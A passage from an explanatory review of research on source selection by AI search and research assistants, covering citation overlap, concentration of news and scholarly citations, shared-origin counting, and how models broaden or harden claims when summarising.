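One possible reason is that Aral and colleagues gave every country equal weight, while the other two figures come from the United States. Outside the United States, ordinary search may return more local sites than an AI Overview does. Aral and colleagues also used a popularity list from Cisco, which ranks domains by how often devices look up their addresses, while the other two teams used Tranco.

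The averaging method could also matter. Aral and colleagues report in their supplement that 23.3 percent of domains in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2 percent in ordinary results. This seems to contradict their finding that AI Overviews link less to the least popular sites, but both can be true if the supplement pools all domains while the main analysis averages the shares from each search.

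The difference is larger for the sources people are most likely to notice. In Grossman and colleagues' audit, the top result in ordinary search came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7 percent of queries, compared with 40 percent for the first source in an AI Overview. On this evidence, AI Overviews probably give American users somewhat more links to less popular sites, though the opposite may well be true globally.

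Using sites outside the top search results doesn't necessarily bring in more information. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53 percent of the domains AI Overviews consulted were absent from the top ten ordinary results, and 27 percent were absent even from the top 100. They then used a language model to list the main concepts that came up for each query, and measured what share of them each system mentioned. Ordinary results covered 78 percent on average, and the AI systems between 71 and 78 percent. The first five ordinary results usually covered most of the concepts.

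Ordinary search had a clearer advantage on vague queries, such as "what is an example of inequality?" On the 10 percent of queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary results typically covered 67 percent of the concepts and AI Overviews covered 55 percent. The researchers read only the titles and snippets of ordinary results, so someone who opened the pages would have found more.

### How much engines overlap

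Tannenbaum found almost no overlap between the pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. The average Jaccard overlap between two products answering the same prompt was 0.0079, and 85 percent of pairs had no page in common. Someone who consults several of these products might therefore expect several independent answers. Copilot cited an average of 4.5 pages per prompt, Perplexity 10, Google 12.1 and ChatGPT 17.8.

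Differences in list length do not explain the result. If each product's list had kept its length but been drawn at random from all the pages that any product cited, the average overlap would have been about 0.13. But that pool excludes suitable pages that no product cited. Two products that each chose ten pages at random from a thousand equally suitable ones would have an overlap of about 0.005. The products may select sources by incompatible criteria, or there may be a great many interchangeable pages about the topic.

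All 15 prompts were about software for tracking a company's visibility in AI search, a subject that attracts a lot of marketing. Tannenbaum, whose company sells such software, has an interest in showing that customers need to monitor several engines. The audit counted a syndicated article at two addresses as two pages. Overlap was higher for domains but still very low, at 0.027.

Broader audits find more agreement. Grossman and colleagues report an average page overlap of 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. An overlap of 1 is an unrealistic standard, because two simultaneous runs of the same query overlapped by only 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

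Traditional search engines also have low overlap with each other. On an overlap measure that gives more weight to top-ranked results, Google and Bing scored 0.14 on 100 queries, while AI Overviews and ordinary Google results scored 0.23 on the full set.

Overlap also depends on whether the auditor counts pages or domains. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems and compared the 100 domains each system cited most. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68 percent. GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped with either by only about 25 percent, partly because it cited almost no social media. Two Google products can therefore link to mostly different pages for a question while drawing on many of the same sites overall.

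### Concentration in news

News shows why concentration and dependence can come apart. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 AI search models between March and May 2025. About 9 percent went to news outlets, distributed as follows:

| Models from | Outlets cited | Share of top 20 | Gini index | Share rated high quality |
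|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 | 96.2% |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 | 89.7% |

Citations by Google's models look more concentrated than those by Perplexity's when measured by top-20 share, but less concentrated when measured by Gini index. Perplexity's models cited many more outlets, including many that they cited only once or twice, and these rarely cited outlets raised the Gini index. Yang's listed shares for the top 20 outlets imply an effective number of about 12 outlets for OpenAI and at least 80 for each of the others.

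Rankings of companies also vary across audits. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covered four consumer markets, including electronics and property. Of the four products it compared, Perplexity had the lowest Gini index (0.67) and Google's AI Mode had the highest (0.78). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) puts ChatGPT at the top of a different group of four. Yang counted only news outlets, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

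The news agencies Reuters and AP received 35 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models. That is a heavy reliance on two organisations, but citing other outlets would not necessarily reduce it, because they reprint much of the agencies' copy. An assistant that replaced five Reuters links with links to five newspapers carrying the same Reuters story would improve every diversity score without adding an independent source. Readers would also find it harder to see where the story came from.

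The detector used in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of copies spanned two outlets, but 165 spanned between 11 and 50. The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs. Agency stories accounted for 52, shared ownership for 40, other syndication for 22, press releases for 8 and republication by an aggregator for 1. The other 27 were false matches caused by text such as login notices.

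The true share of copied news is probably higher, because the sample contained only 28 percent of the collection and many copies had no matching article in it. The detector also missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded, although it caught 92 percent of reprints with small edits. A second method compared the names of people, places and organisations in two reports. It distinguished those machine rewrites from independent reports very well, but recognised only 17 percent of real articles that drew on the same source.

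### Counting origins

A count of links can overstate how many sources support a claim, even when no page is a copy of another. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua before it took place, and Google's AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won, so the effective number of sources for that claim was 1.

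*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* provides the best direct count of origins in real answers. The researchers, from Tencent and two Chinese universities, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them, or 33 percent, several links supported the main claim but led to fewer than two separate origins. Only four answers failed because they lacked a second supporting source, so counting links would have missed nearly all of the problem.

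This figure covers one product and questions with short, checkable answers, for which one good origin is often enough. Still, it shows that the problem is common in at least one widely used assistant and can affect correct answers.

The researchers also trained a small model to grade answers by their evidence, then used its grades to train another model to write answers. The second model always received the same documents, so it could improve only by using them differently. The share of its answers that passed the test for independent origins rose from 31 to 62 percent, so some of the documents must have contained independent support that the model had not used before training. However, a different language model judged the results, and it could have shared some of the grader's mistakes about which sources were independent.

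Liu and colleagues point out that two articles can share an origin for one claim but not for another. Origins therefore have to be counted separately for each claim, and a whole report has no single effective number of origins.

Medicine has a fairly clear rule for what counts as independent evidence. The instructions to models in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) define it as evidence from a different study, trial or group of participants. A follow-up report or subgroup analysis of the same trial does not count, even if published separately. The rule identifies separate data, but separate studies can still share a flaw, as the lung surgery studies did.

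A simulation in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that misjudging how many origins a set of reports has can make an estimate less reliable. A program combined 16 reports into an estimate with a range of uncertainty. When all 16 shared one origin, the range contained the true value 40 percent of the time if the program treated them as independent, and 86 percent if it accounted for the shared origin. When the reports had 16 separate origins, the figure was 93 percent with either method.

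### Diversity against quality

More sources protect readers against a mistake in any one of them, but the benefit depends on how reliable the sources are. In an earlier example, one highly reliable source raised confidence in a claim from 10 to 91 percent. Ten independent sources could do much less if each would make the claim 55 percent of the time when it was true and 50 percent of the time when it was false. If all ten made the claim, each would multiply its odds by 1.1, for a total factor of about 2.6, and confidence would rise from 10 to only 22 percent. The ten weak sources would still score higher than the single reliable one on any measure of diversity.

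In Yang's data, the company with the most concentrated citations also cited the largest share of high-quality news. Zhang and colleagues argue that greater diversity helps credibility, citing Gemini, which relied on few sources and had the lowest credibility scores. But this result depends heavily on how one rating service scores particular sites. Wikipedia made up 41 percent of Gemini's rated citations and scored just below the middle of the scale. Bing did best largely because its own domain, bing.com, made up 28 percent of its rated citations and had a high score, though few people would regard a search engine's own pages as better evidence than an encyclopaedia.

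Aral and colleagues want AI companies to adopt "diversity quotas for reliable sources". Limiting the quotas to reliable sources addresses part of the objection, although the credibility ratings they used covered only about a fifth of domains. The insole report would still meet a quota based on domains if the newspaper and the magazine counted as reliable. Their advice to readers, which is to open at least two primary sources behind an AI answer when making important decisions, is more useful here. Someone who tried this with the insoles would soon notice that most of the links led to the same trial.

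Counting viewpoints raises a different difficulty, because a range of views is useful only for some questions. Kirsten and colleagues took questions that could be answered yes, no or "mixed" and labelled the answer in each of the top ten ordinary search results. All ten agreed for only 16 percent of the questions. An AI answer gives a single verdict, which hides disagreement that a reader may need to know about. But a range of opinions doesn't help with a factual question such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, which was one of those in the study.

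Giving both sides equal space can also misrepresent settled evidence. Suppose 20 equally good studies have tested whether a vaccine causes a disease, and 19 found no link. An answer that cites one study from each side has an effective number of viewpoints of 2, the highest possible score for two sides. An answer that cites all 20 scores 1.1, but represents the evidence much more accurately.

By the same standard, authors writing about the muscle disease should have cited the six critical papers far more often than they did.

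## Which papers AI systems choose to cite

Highly cited papers tend to attract more citations partly because they are already highly cited. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have much will receive more. The effect can create large citation gaps between papers of equal quality. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new author cites one of them, with odds proportional to the citations each paper already has. After many authors have chosen, there is an even chance that one paper has more than three times as many citations as the other, purely through early luck.

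An AI research assistant could add to this concentration in three ways. Retrieval may rank highly cited papers first, so that the rest never reach the model. Among the papers that do, the model may be more likely to choose those with signs of status, such as a famous author or a high citation count. It may also be more likely to choose papers with certain kinds of title and abstract, even without those signs. A developer could address the first cause by changing the ranking and the second by hiding names and citation counts, but neither change would affect the third.

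### Citing from memory

Early tests could not separate these causes because the models had no search tool and cited from memory. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. About two-thirds of the papers it suggested existed. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the original references, and the gap remained after controlling for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

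*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and 10,000 papers from many fields. About 90 percent of the real papers GPT-4o suggested were in the top 10 percent by citations for their field and year. Over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the share in the human reference lists.

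Part of this may come from how models memorize titles. A famous paper's title appears many times in the training data, so a model is more likely to reproduce it correctly. If the model garbles an obscure paper's title, the suggestion counts as non-existent and drops out of the comparison.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Ten models suggested references in four fields, and the median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to about 1,130 across models. When the references were checked against three databases, GPT-5 mini had the lowest failure rate (11 percent), and it also had one of the highest median citation counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest failure rate (57 percent) and one of the lowest medians.

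Naser also found that references produced by three or more models were real 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for those that only one model produced. Agreement between models is therefore a good test of whether a paper exists. But models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so a researcher who kept only the references they agreed on would probably end up with a narrower list.

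### Choosing from thirty papers

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, designed an experiment to isolate preferences for the text. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded classics and obscure work.

Each prompt gave a model 30 of these papers, drawn at random with equal probability. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers made up the author names, reassigned the years at random and hid the journals and citation counts. The model wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten of the papers. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts, so each paper appeared about 30 times per model.

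The researchers compared every model with random choice from the same panels. Under random choice, the 12 most-cited papers (the top tenth) received 15.6 percent of citations. This is more than a tenth because some papers get more citations by chance, and the researchers identified the top tenth after counting the citations. In the models' texts, the top tenth received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent.

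If a model cited the same 12 papers every time it saw them, they would receive about 360 of its 1,200 citations, or 30 percent, which is about the upper end of that range. Each model also left between 2 and 20 of the papers uncited. If a model chose at random, the chance of it passing over a given paper all 30 times it appeared would be (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000.

Random choice is a baseline, not an ideal. Some papers are more useful in a review than others, and a good reader would presumably favour them too. The researchers therefore gave 53 of the same prompts to eight experts on the subject:

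| Results on 53 prompts | Share of top tenth | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 18.7% | about 1.6 |
| Experts, pooled | 18.9% | 2 |
| Eleven models | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |

The models' choices were about as concentrated when the researchers asked only for a list of papers as when the models also had to write about them. The experts only had to select papers, but this difference in task does not explain the gap.

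The human data are weaker. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The researchers report the same result without that person, but that leaves only 12 prompts. The experts' choices were also close to random, since their preferences in one half of the prompts did not predict those in the other half. Varied interests could explain this, but so could hasty choices. The experiment gives good evidence that these experts did not share the models' strong preferences, but it does not show whose selections would have made a better review.

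### A shared preference

Alemohammad and colleagues summarize each model's citation preferences in a "preference map", which lists how often the model cited each paper when shown it, minus the rate expected from random choice. If the expected rate is 0.33, a paper cited in 24 of 30 appearances would score 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and one cited in 3 of 30 would score −0.23.

The eleven maps were similar, with an average correlation of 0.65, and a single pattern accounted for about 70 percent of the variation across models. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. On average, 19 percent of the papers in a panel received no citation from any of the eleven models. If each model had independently picked a third of the papers at random, about 1 percent would have gone uncited.

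The models tended to cite papers on core methods and theory more often than papers on applications. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* was among the papers they cited most, while a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions was near the bottom. This may be reasonable for a general review of the technique, but it becomes a problem if a researcher who works on applications relies on the same list.

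Further tests on GPT-5 mini showed that the preference depended mainly on what the papers were about. Its map barely changed when other models rewrote every title and abstract, as long as the rewrites preserved the meaning. When the researchers attached each title and abstract to a different paper's invented author, year and place in the list, the preference moved with the text. The invented authors and years still accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the map, mostly because of the surnames, which were unrelated to the papers' content.

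It is unclear where the preference comes from. The models may independently rate certain topics as more central, or they may have learned from their training data what researchers usually cite. They could also recognise some papers from a paraphrase. A paper's past status could therefore influence a model's choice even when the prompt contains no sign of that status.

### Why mixing models helps only a little

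If each model had its own favourites, people could spread citations more widely by using several. Suppose that a model's excess concentration, meaning the amount above random choice, has a part *S* that all models share and a part *O* that is peculiar to each one. If the peculiar parts are unrelated, the excess left after using *L* models equally is roughly

*S* + *O*/*L*

With *S* = 70 and *O* = 30, the excess would be 80 with three models and 73 with ten. Adding more models could not bring it below 70.

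In the experiment, using all eleven models equally left 72 percent of the average model's excess. The researchers chose the best mix using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, where it left 55 percent. Most of this improvement came from avoiding the most concentrated models. The best mix used only the three least concentrated ones, and the best single model left 60 percent.

These figures all depend on the limit of ten citations. In trials without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random. The preference therefore matters most when space is short, as in an answer of a few paragraphs, and may matter much less in a report with a hundred references. The experiment also covered only one technical topic. Results could differ in a field with a few dominant classics or one with rival schools.

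### Adding papers written by models

The researchers also ran the test for 12 rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models. They left out the Claude models, which could not keep to the citation limit over repeated rounds. Each model wrote 120 papers per round, which joined the pool for its next round, and the panels remained random. By the last round, the pool held 1,440 papers and the average panel contained only 2.4 of the real ones.

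As real papers became rarer, the models cited each one more often when they saw it. The average rate rose from 33 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the last, while under random choice it stayed near 32 percent. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100 to 15.6 percent, still about twice their 8 percent share of the places in a panel.

Competition explains at least part of the rising rate. If a model favours real papers, each one is more likely to be cited in a panel with few others. When the same real paper appeared in several panels in the same round, each additional real competitor lowered its chance of citation by about 3 percentage points in the model with the largest effect. All eight models showed some decline, though in two it was too small to rule out chance. The results do not show why models favoured the real papers, which may have been better than the generated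 ones.

In this experiment, being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear in later panels. In a search tool that ranks papers by citation count, it does, and this feedback drives the Matthew effect. Citations could therefore become concentrated faster in practice than in the experiment, unless researchers reject the models' suggestions.

### Fewer critical citations

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models endorse, criticise and merely mention other papers in the same proportions as human authors do. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed almost 64,000 sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences on either side of each gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. The models then wrote a new sentence from memory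 and named the works it cited.

A separate model then labelled the original and replacement sentences. It labelled 19 percent of the human citations and between 10.7 and 17.2 percent of the models' as "contrasting", meaning that they cited work the authors disagreed with, competed against or claimed to improve on. Five of the six models also wrote a higher share of supporting citations than the human authors, up to 41 percent compared with 21 percent.

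One paper stated that language models fail to achieve a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. In place of that sentence, GPT-5.1 wrote that language models can show such abilities, and cited a different paper in support. The models replaced 12.5 to 31.1 percent of contrasting human sentences with supporting ones, but only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of supporting sentences with contrasting ones.

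Missing information would not by itself produce a surplus of support. The missing sentence may often have been the only sign that the authors disagreed with a paper, in which case nobody could have restored the disagreement. But a model that guessed in the usual proportions would match the human totals, and a cautious one would write more neutral mentions. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract also made almost no difference. Three human raters saw the same change in tone in a small sample of its sentences, so the change was not just a quirk of the model that did the labelling.

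Reliance on memory does not seem to explain the shortage of criticism either. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search on 599 gaps, a third of which had originally held a contrasting sentence. GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting sentences for 10.2 percent of the gaps with search and 10.9 percent without. They ran this test on only one model, and searching the web for a missing sentence differs from a deep research agent's search for evidence on a question.

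The models also favoured highly cited papers, especially when supporting a claim. The papers DeepSeek-V3.2 cited as support had about 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did. The models' contrasting citations were also to papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices, although criticism in a fast-moving field often concerns recent work.

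The popularity comparison covers only references that the researchers could match to a database. They matched 87 percent of the human references but only 40 to 82 percent of the models' references, depending on the model. In a sample of GPT-5.1's unmatched references, 79 percent had inaccurate titles or did not exist. The models may have been more likely to get the details of famous papers right, as in the earlier tests from memory.

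This shortage of criticism resembles the citation bias Greenberg found in research on the muscle disease, but in language technology, a contrasting citation often names a rival method that the authors claim to beat. Omitting it does not necessarily hide evidence against a claim, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether models omit contrary evidence on disputed questions. Human authors are not an unbiased standard either, since only 21 of the 675 citations in Greenberg's network were critical.

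Still, because the models favour popular papers and supportive sentences, they would be unlikely to bring up papers like the six critical ones that Greenberg found unless the user asked for contrary evidence. Those papers had few citations, and their main value in a review would have been to contradict the accepted view.

### Evidence that AI tools broaden citation

Liu and colleagues also found that human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 percent for the models. Citing close colleagues can be appropriate, since they often work on the same problem, but a model's suggestion from outside the group may bring in evidence that its members have overlooked.

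However, the test gave the models little opportunity to favour an author's colleagues, because the prompts did not name the authors and the papers were newer than the models' training data. Algaba and colleagues' study of 10,000 papers provides better evidence, because GPT-4o had the authors' names and still suggested fewer of those authors' own papers than they had cited.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how researchers' reading and citing changed after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Using records of 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, a large repository of scientific papers, they compared visitors who came from Bing with visitors who came from Google over the same period. This comparison should cancel out trends that affected both groups.

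After the launch, Bing visitors opened books 26.3 percent more often relative to Google visitors. They also opened documents that were slightly newer, by about two months at the median, and had fewer citations. These last two changes are the opposite of what we would expect if AI search simply sent people to older, highly cited work.

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of about two million papers from three repositories. They compared authors before and after these signs first appeared with similar authors who showed none. The AI users became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books. They also cited works that were about four and a half months newer on average and had about 2 percent less citation impact.

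These results come from real research, and they count against the view that AI tools inevitably push scientists toward famous papers. But the effects are small, apart from the change for books, and the researchers say they have not established cause and effect. The new chatbot may have attracted people with different interests to Bing. Signs of AI in an abstract show that an author used it for writing, but that author may have searched for papers by hand.

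AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the research team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real and is studying invented ones separately. The data end in June 2024, before deep research agents became available, so they cannot show how agents that choose their own sources affect citation.

The results of Kusumegi and colleagues can be reconciled with those of Alemohammad and colleagues. Scientists may use AI to find unfamiliar work and then choose what to cite themselves, whereas the experiment with 120 papers left the choice to the model. The measures also differ. If a thousand authors all replaced the same classic with the same little-known paper, the average citation count of their references would fall, but their lists would be just as alike as before.

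### One question, two reference lists

A research assistant that searches the literature may cite quite different papers than a model working from memory would. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) examines Asta, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Asta retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts from the Semantic Scholar database, then writes a report from the 50 most relevant passages. The researchers asked it ten questions about measuring and evaluating research, then repeated them four days later.

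Asta cited little-known work as well as famous work. The median citation count for its references ranged from 4 to 62 across the questions, far below the medians in the hundreds that Naser found for models without search. Of the 262 references in the first set of reports, 28 had no citations. The subjects differ too much for a direct comparison, but search probably helps a model cite papers it could not recall.

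Search also has biases. Semantic Scholar's developers, quoted by Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, say that it "emphasizes direct title matches and highly-cited papers with recent publication dates". Asta can search about 108 million abstracts but the full text of only about 12 million open-access papers. It may therefore be unable to find a contrary result that appears only in the body of a paywalled paper.

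Three outlets, *Scientometrics*, *PLoS ONE* and arXiv, supplied about 30 percent of the references, though each of them publishes work from many separate groups.

The reference lists often changed between the first and second reports on the same question. Only 13 of the 38 references in the first report on whether open-access papers receive more citations appeared in the second, compared with 21 of 22 for the question on schools of thought in research evaluation. Some of the changes may reflect weekly database updates or slight changes in how Asta classified four of the ten questions. The number of papers Asta cited was unrelated to the number its search marked as relevant, so some of the selection happens at a later stage that users cannot see.

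This instability makes it risky to read much into a paper's absence from one report. Asta might leave out a contrary study one day and cite it another. Asking again takes only two to four minutes and may turn up such a study, but the second run searches the same database, so it cannot find papers that the database lacks.

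## How claims change when AI tools restate them

When an AI research assistant puts its sources' findings into its own words, it can make the claims broader or more certain, even if nobody intends this.

### One finding, three restatements

Suppose the insole company had published its trial as a careful scientific paper. An AI tool summarises the paper, a blogger relies on the summary but cites the paper, and an AI research assistant later cites the blog.

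| Text | Wording | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Among 48 residents of one care home, falls were 30 percent lower after six months, which may be due to the insoles. Residents with walking frames fell as often as before. | |
| AI summary | In 48 care-home residents, sensor insoles may have cut falls by 30 percent. | the contrary result |
| Blog | Sensor insoles may cut falls among older people by 30 percent. | the sample |
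| AI report | Sensor insoles cut falls among older people by 30 percent. | the hedge |

The AI report changes "may cut" to "cut" without any new data, which Greenberg calls transmutation. The blog cites a result from one care home for a claim about older people in general, which is diversion. The summary's omission is harder to classify. Everything in the summary's sentence is in the paper, so the omission leads to diversion only when someone cites the paper as evidence that the insoles help people with walking frames.

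In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort incorrect citations into nine types. The blog's sentence fits the type they call "over-generalization". A lost hedge has no type of its own and would probably count as over-generalization too. The summary's sentence would count as correct, because under their definition a citation is incorrect only if the source does not support the sentence's claim.

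Each text differs from the one before it by one small change, so a reader can see all three losses only by comparing the AI report with the original paper.

### Broader and more certain

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often the scope of a finding grows in a single step. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts or articles. A text counted as generalised if it stated a result in any of these ways:

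- as a fact about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- in the present tense, where the past tense would refer only to the people studied
- as a recommendation

Only 20 of 100 medical abstracts stated a general conclusion rather than just the study's results. When asked simply to summarise the abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts in how often they did this. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

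Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly made things worse. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the present tense is a weak sign of overgeneralisation. In the paper's breakdown of results for four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries for each model equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" often won't mislead anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

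All ten models are now old. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones, but they measured certainty instead of scope. The models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings, either as a plain paraphrase or as if for the *New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. Its verdicts matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the rates are approximate. The largest models tested gave these results for the news version:

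| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so AI rewriting does not always inflate a claim. Five smaller models paraphrased, simplified or summarised whole abstracts, which is closer to what a research assistant does. They changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. However, Belem and colleagues have not fully validated the version of their certainty measure used for whole abstracts.

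Models in the experiment also paraphrased their own output five times in a row. For scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first round. Sentences from radiology reports kept changing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain grew from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to drop. A real chain of restatements would mix different models, people and formats, and might include writers trying to attract readers, which this experiment did not.

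When an explicit instruction to preserve certainty was added to two more general instructions, the share of news rewrites that altered certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common. That should reduce the overall drift toward certainty, but it does little to help a reader who sees only one of the altered sentences.

An assistant may also start from the part of a paper that states the main result most strongly. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusions stated the main result in about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. All eight journals belong to one publisher and a single model did the rating, but the result matters because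 agents often read only an abstract or a short excerpt. In the insole example, the sentence about walking frames might appear only in the discussion.

Models also tend to drop criticism of the work they cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu and colleagues found that when models replaced sentences that criticised or competed with the cited work, only 35 to 51 percent of the replacements still did so.

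### Checking statements against sources

Other audits start from a finished answer and check whether the cited pages support it. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, split each answer into statements and built two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One table records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources actually support it. Here are both tables combined for an invented answer about the insoles:

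| Statement | Newspaper | Trial paper | Seller's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial had 48 participants | cited | supports | – |
| Falls dropped by 30 percent in the trial | cited, supports | supports | supports |
| A pair costs €200 | – | – | cited, supports |
| Many hospitals use the insoles | cited | – | – |

Two of the four citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 50 percent. The answer cites two of the five places where a source supports a statement, so its thoroughness is 40 percent. No source supports the claim about hospitals, so 25 percent of the statements are unsupported.

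Another measure is the share of sources needed to support every statement that has any support. Here it is two out of three, because the newspaper supports no statement that the other two don't. This measure would usefully mark most of five copied pages as unnecessary, but it would also mark a second independent trial as unnecessary if it had the same result as the first.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine AI search and deep research products in August 2025. OpenAI's deep research agent did best, with 12.5 percent of its relevant statements unsupported, while Perplexity's did worst, with 97.5 percent. Perplexity's figure is so high that there may have been a fault in collecting the sources. The paper reports that citation accuracy ranged from 50 to 79 percent across the five deep research products, but it also gives a figure of 40 percent for Gemini, which scored lowest.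 The researchers used a language model to classify whether each source supported each statement, and its classifications agreed only moderately with those of human checkers.

The audit also included 168 leading questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. Between 55 and 95 percent of the deep research answers were one-sided, meaning they included no statement supporting one of the two sides. Such an answer can cite its sources perfectly and still leave out contrary evidence, as the summary of the insole paper did.

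The figure that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support comes from a more recent and much larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting 7,583 overviews into claims. Of the 98,020 claims they could check against the text of the cited pages, 11.0 percent lacked support: no cited page mentioned 7.0 percent, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent.

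The true rate may be lower. Xu and colleagues did not read social media posts or videos, and if these posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages had often changed before the researchers fetched them, so some correct forecasts counted as errors. But the researchers also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even vaguely, which may have made the measured rate too low.

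### Longer searches

Reading more pages gives an agent a better chance of finding the right one, but also more facts to mix up. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested two agents under seven limits on tool use, between 2 and 150 calls. As the limit rose, the share of citations whose page supported the stated facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92 percent of links worked and at least 92 percent of citations led to a page on the right topic. A reader who clicked a link and skimmed the page would therefore rarely notice a problem.

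More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred between 2 and 10 uses, which is still a short search. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble keeping facts apart as it gathers more of them.

Their method of matching citations to sentences may explain part of the decline. When several uncited sentences came before a cited one, they tested the cited page against all of them. If an agent writes three sentences of background and then cites a page for the fourth, the page may fully support the fourth sentence and still fail the test. If longer searches lead agents to write longer passages between citations, the score would fall even if the citations were just as good. They also do not report how many citations there were at each level. The experiment is fairly good evidence that longer searches do not by themselves improve factual support, but weaker evidence of how much harm they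 do.

### How often people misquote their sources

People make these mistakes too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references, mostly in medical journals. It estimates that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and 8.0 percent seriously misrepresented the source. The error rate had not improved since the 1980s.

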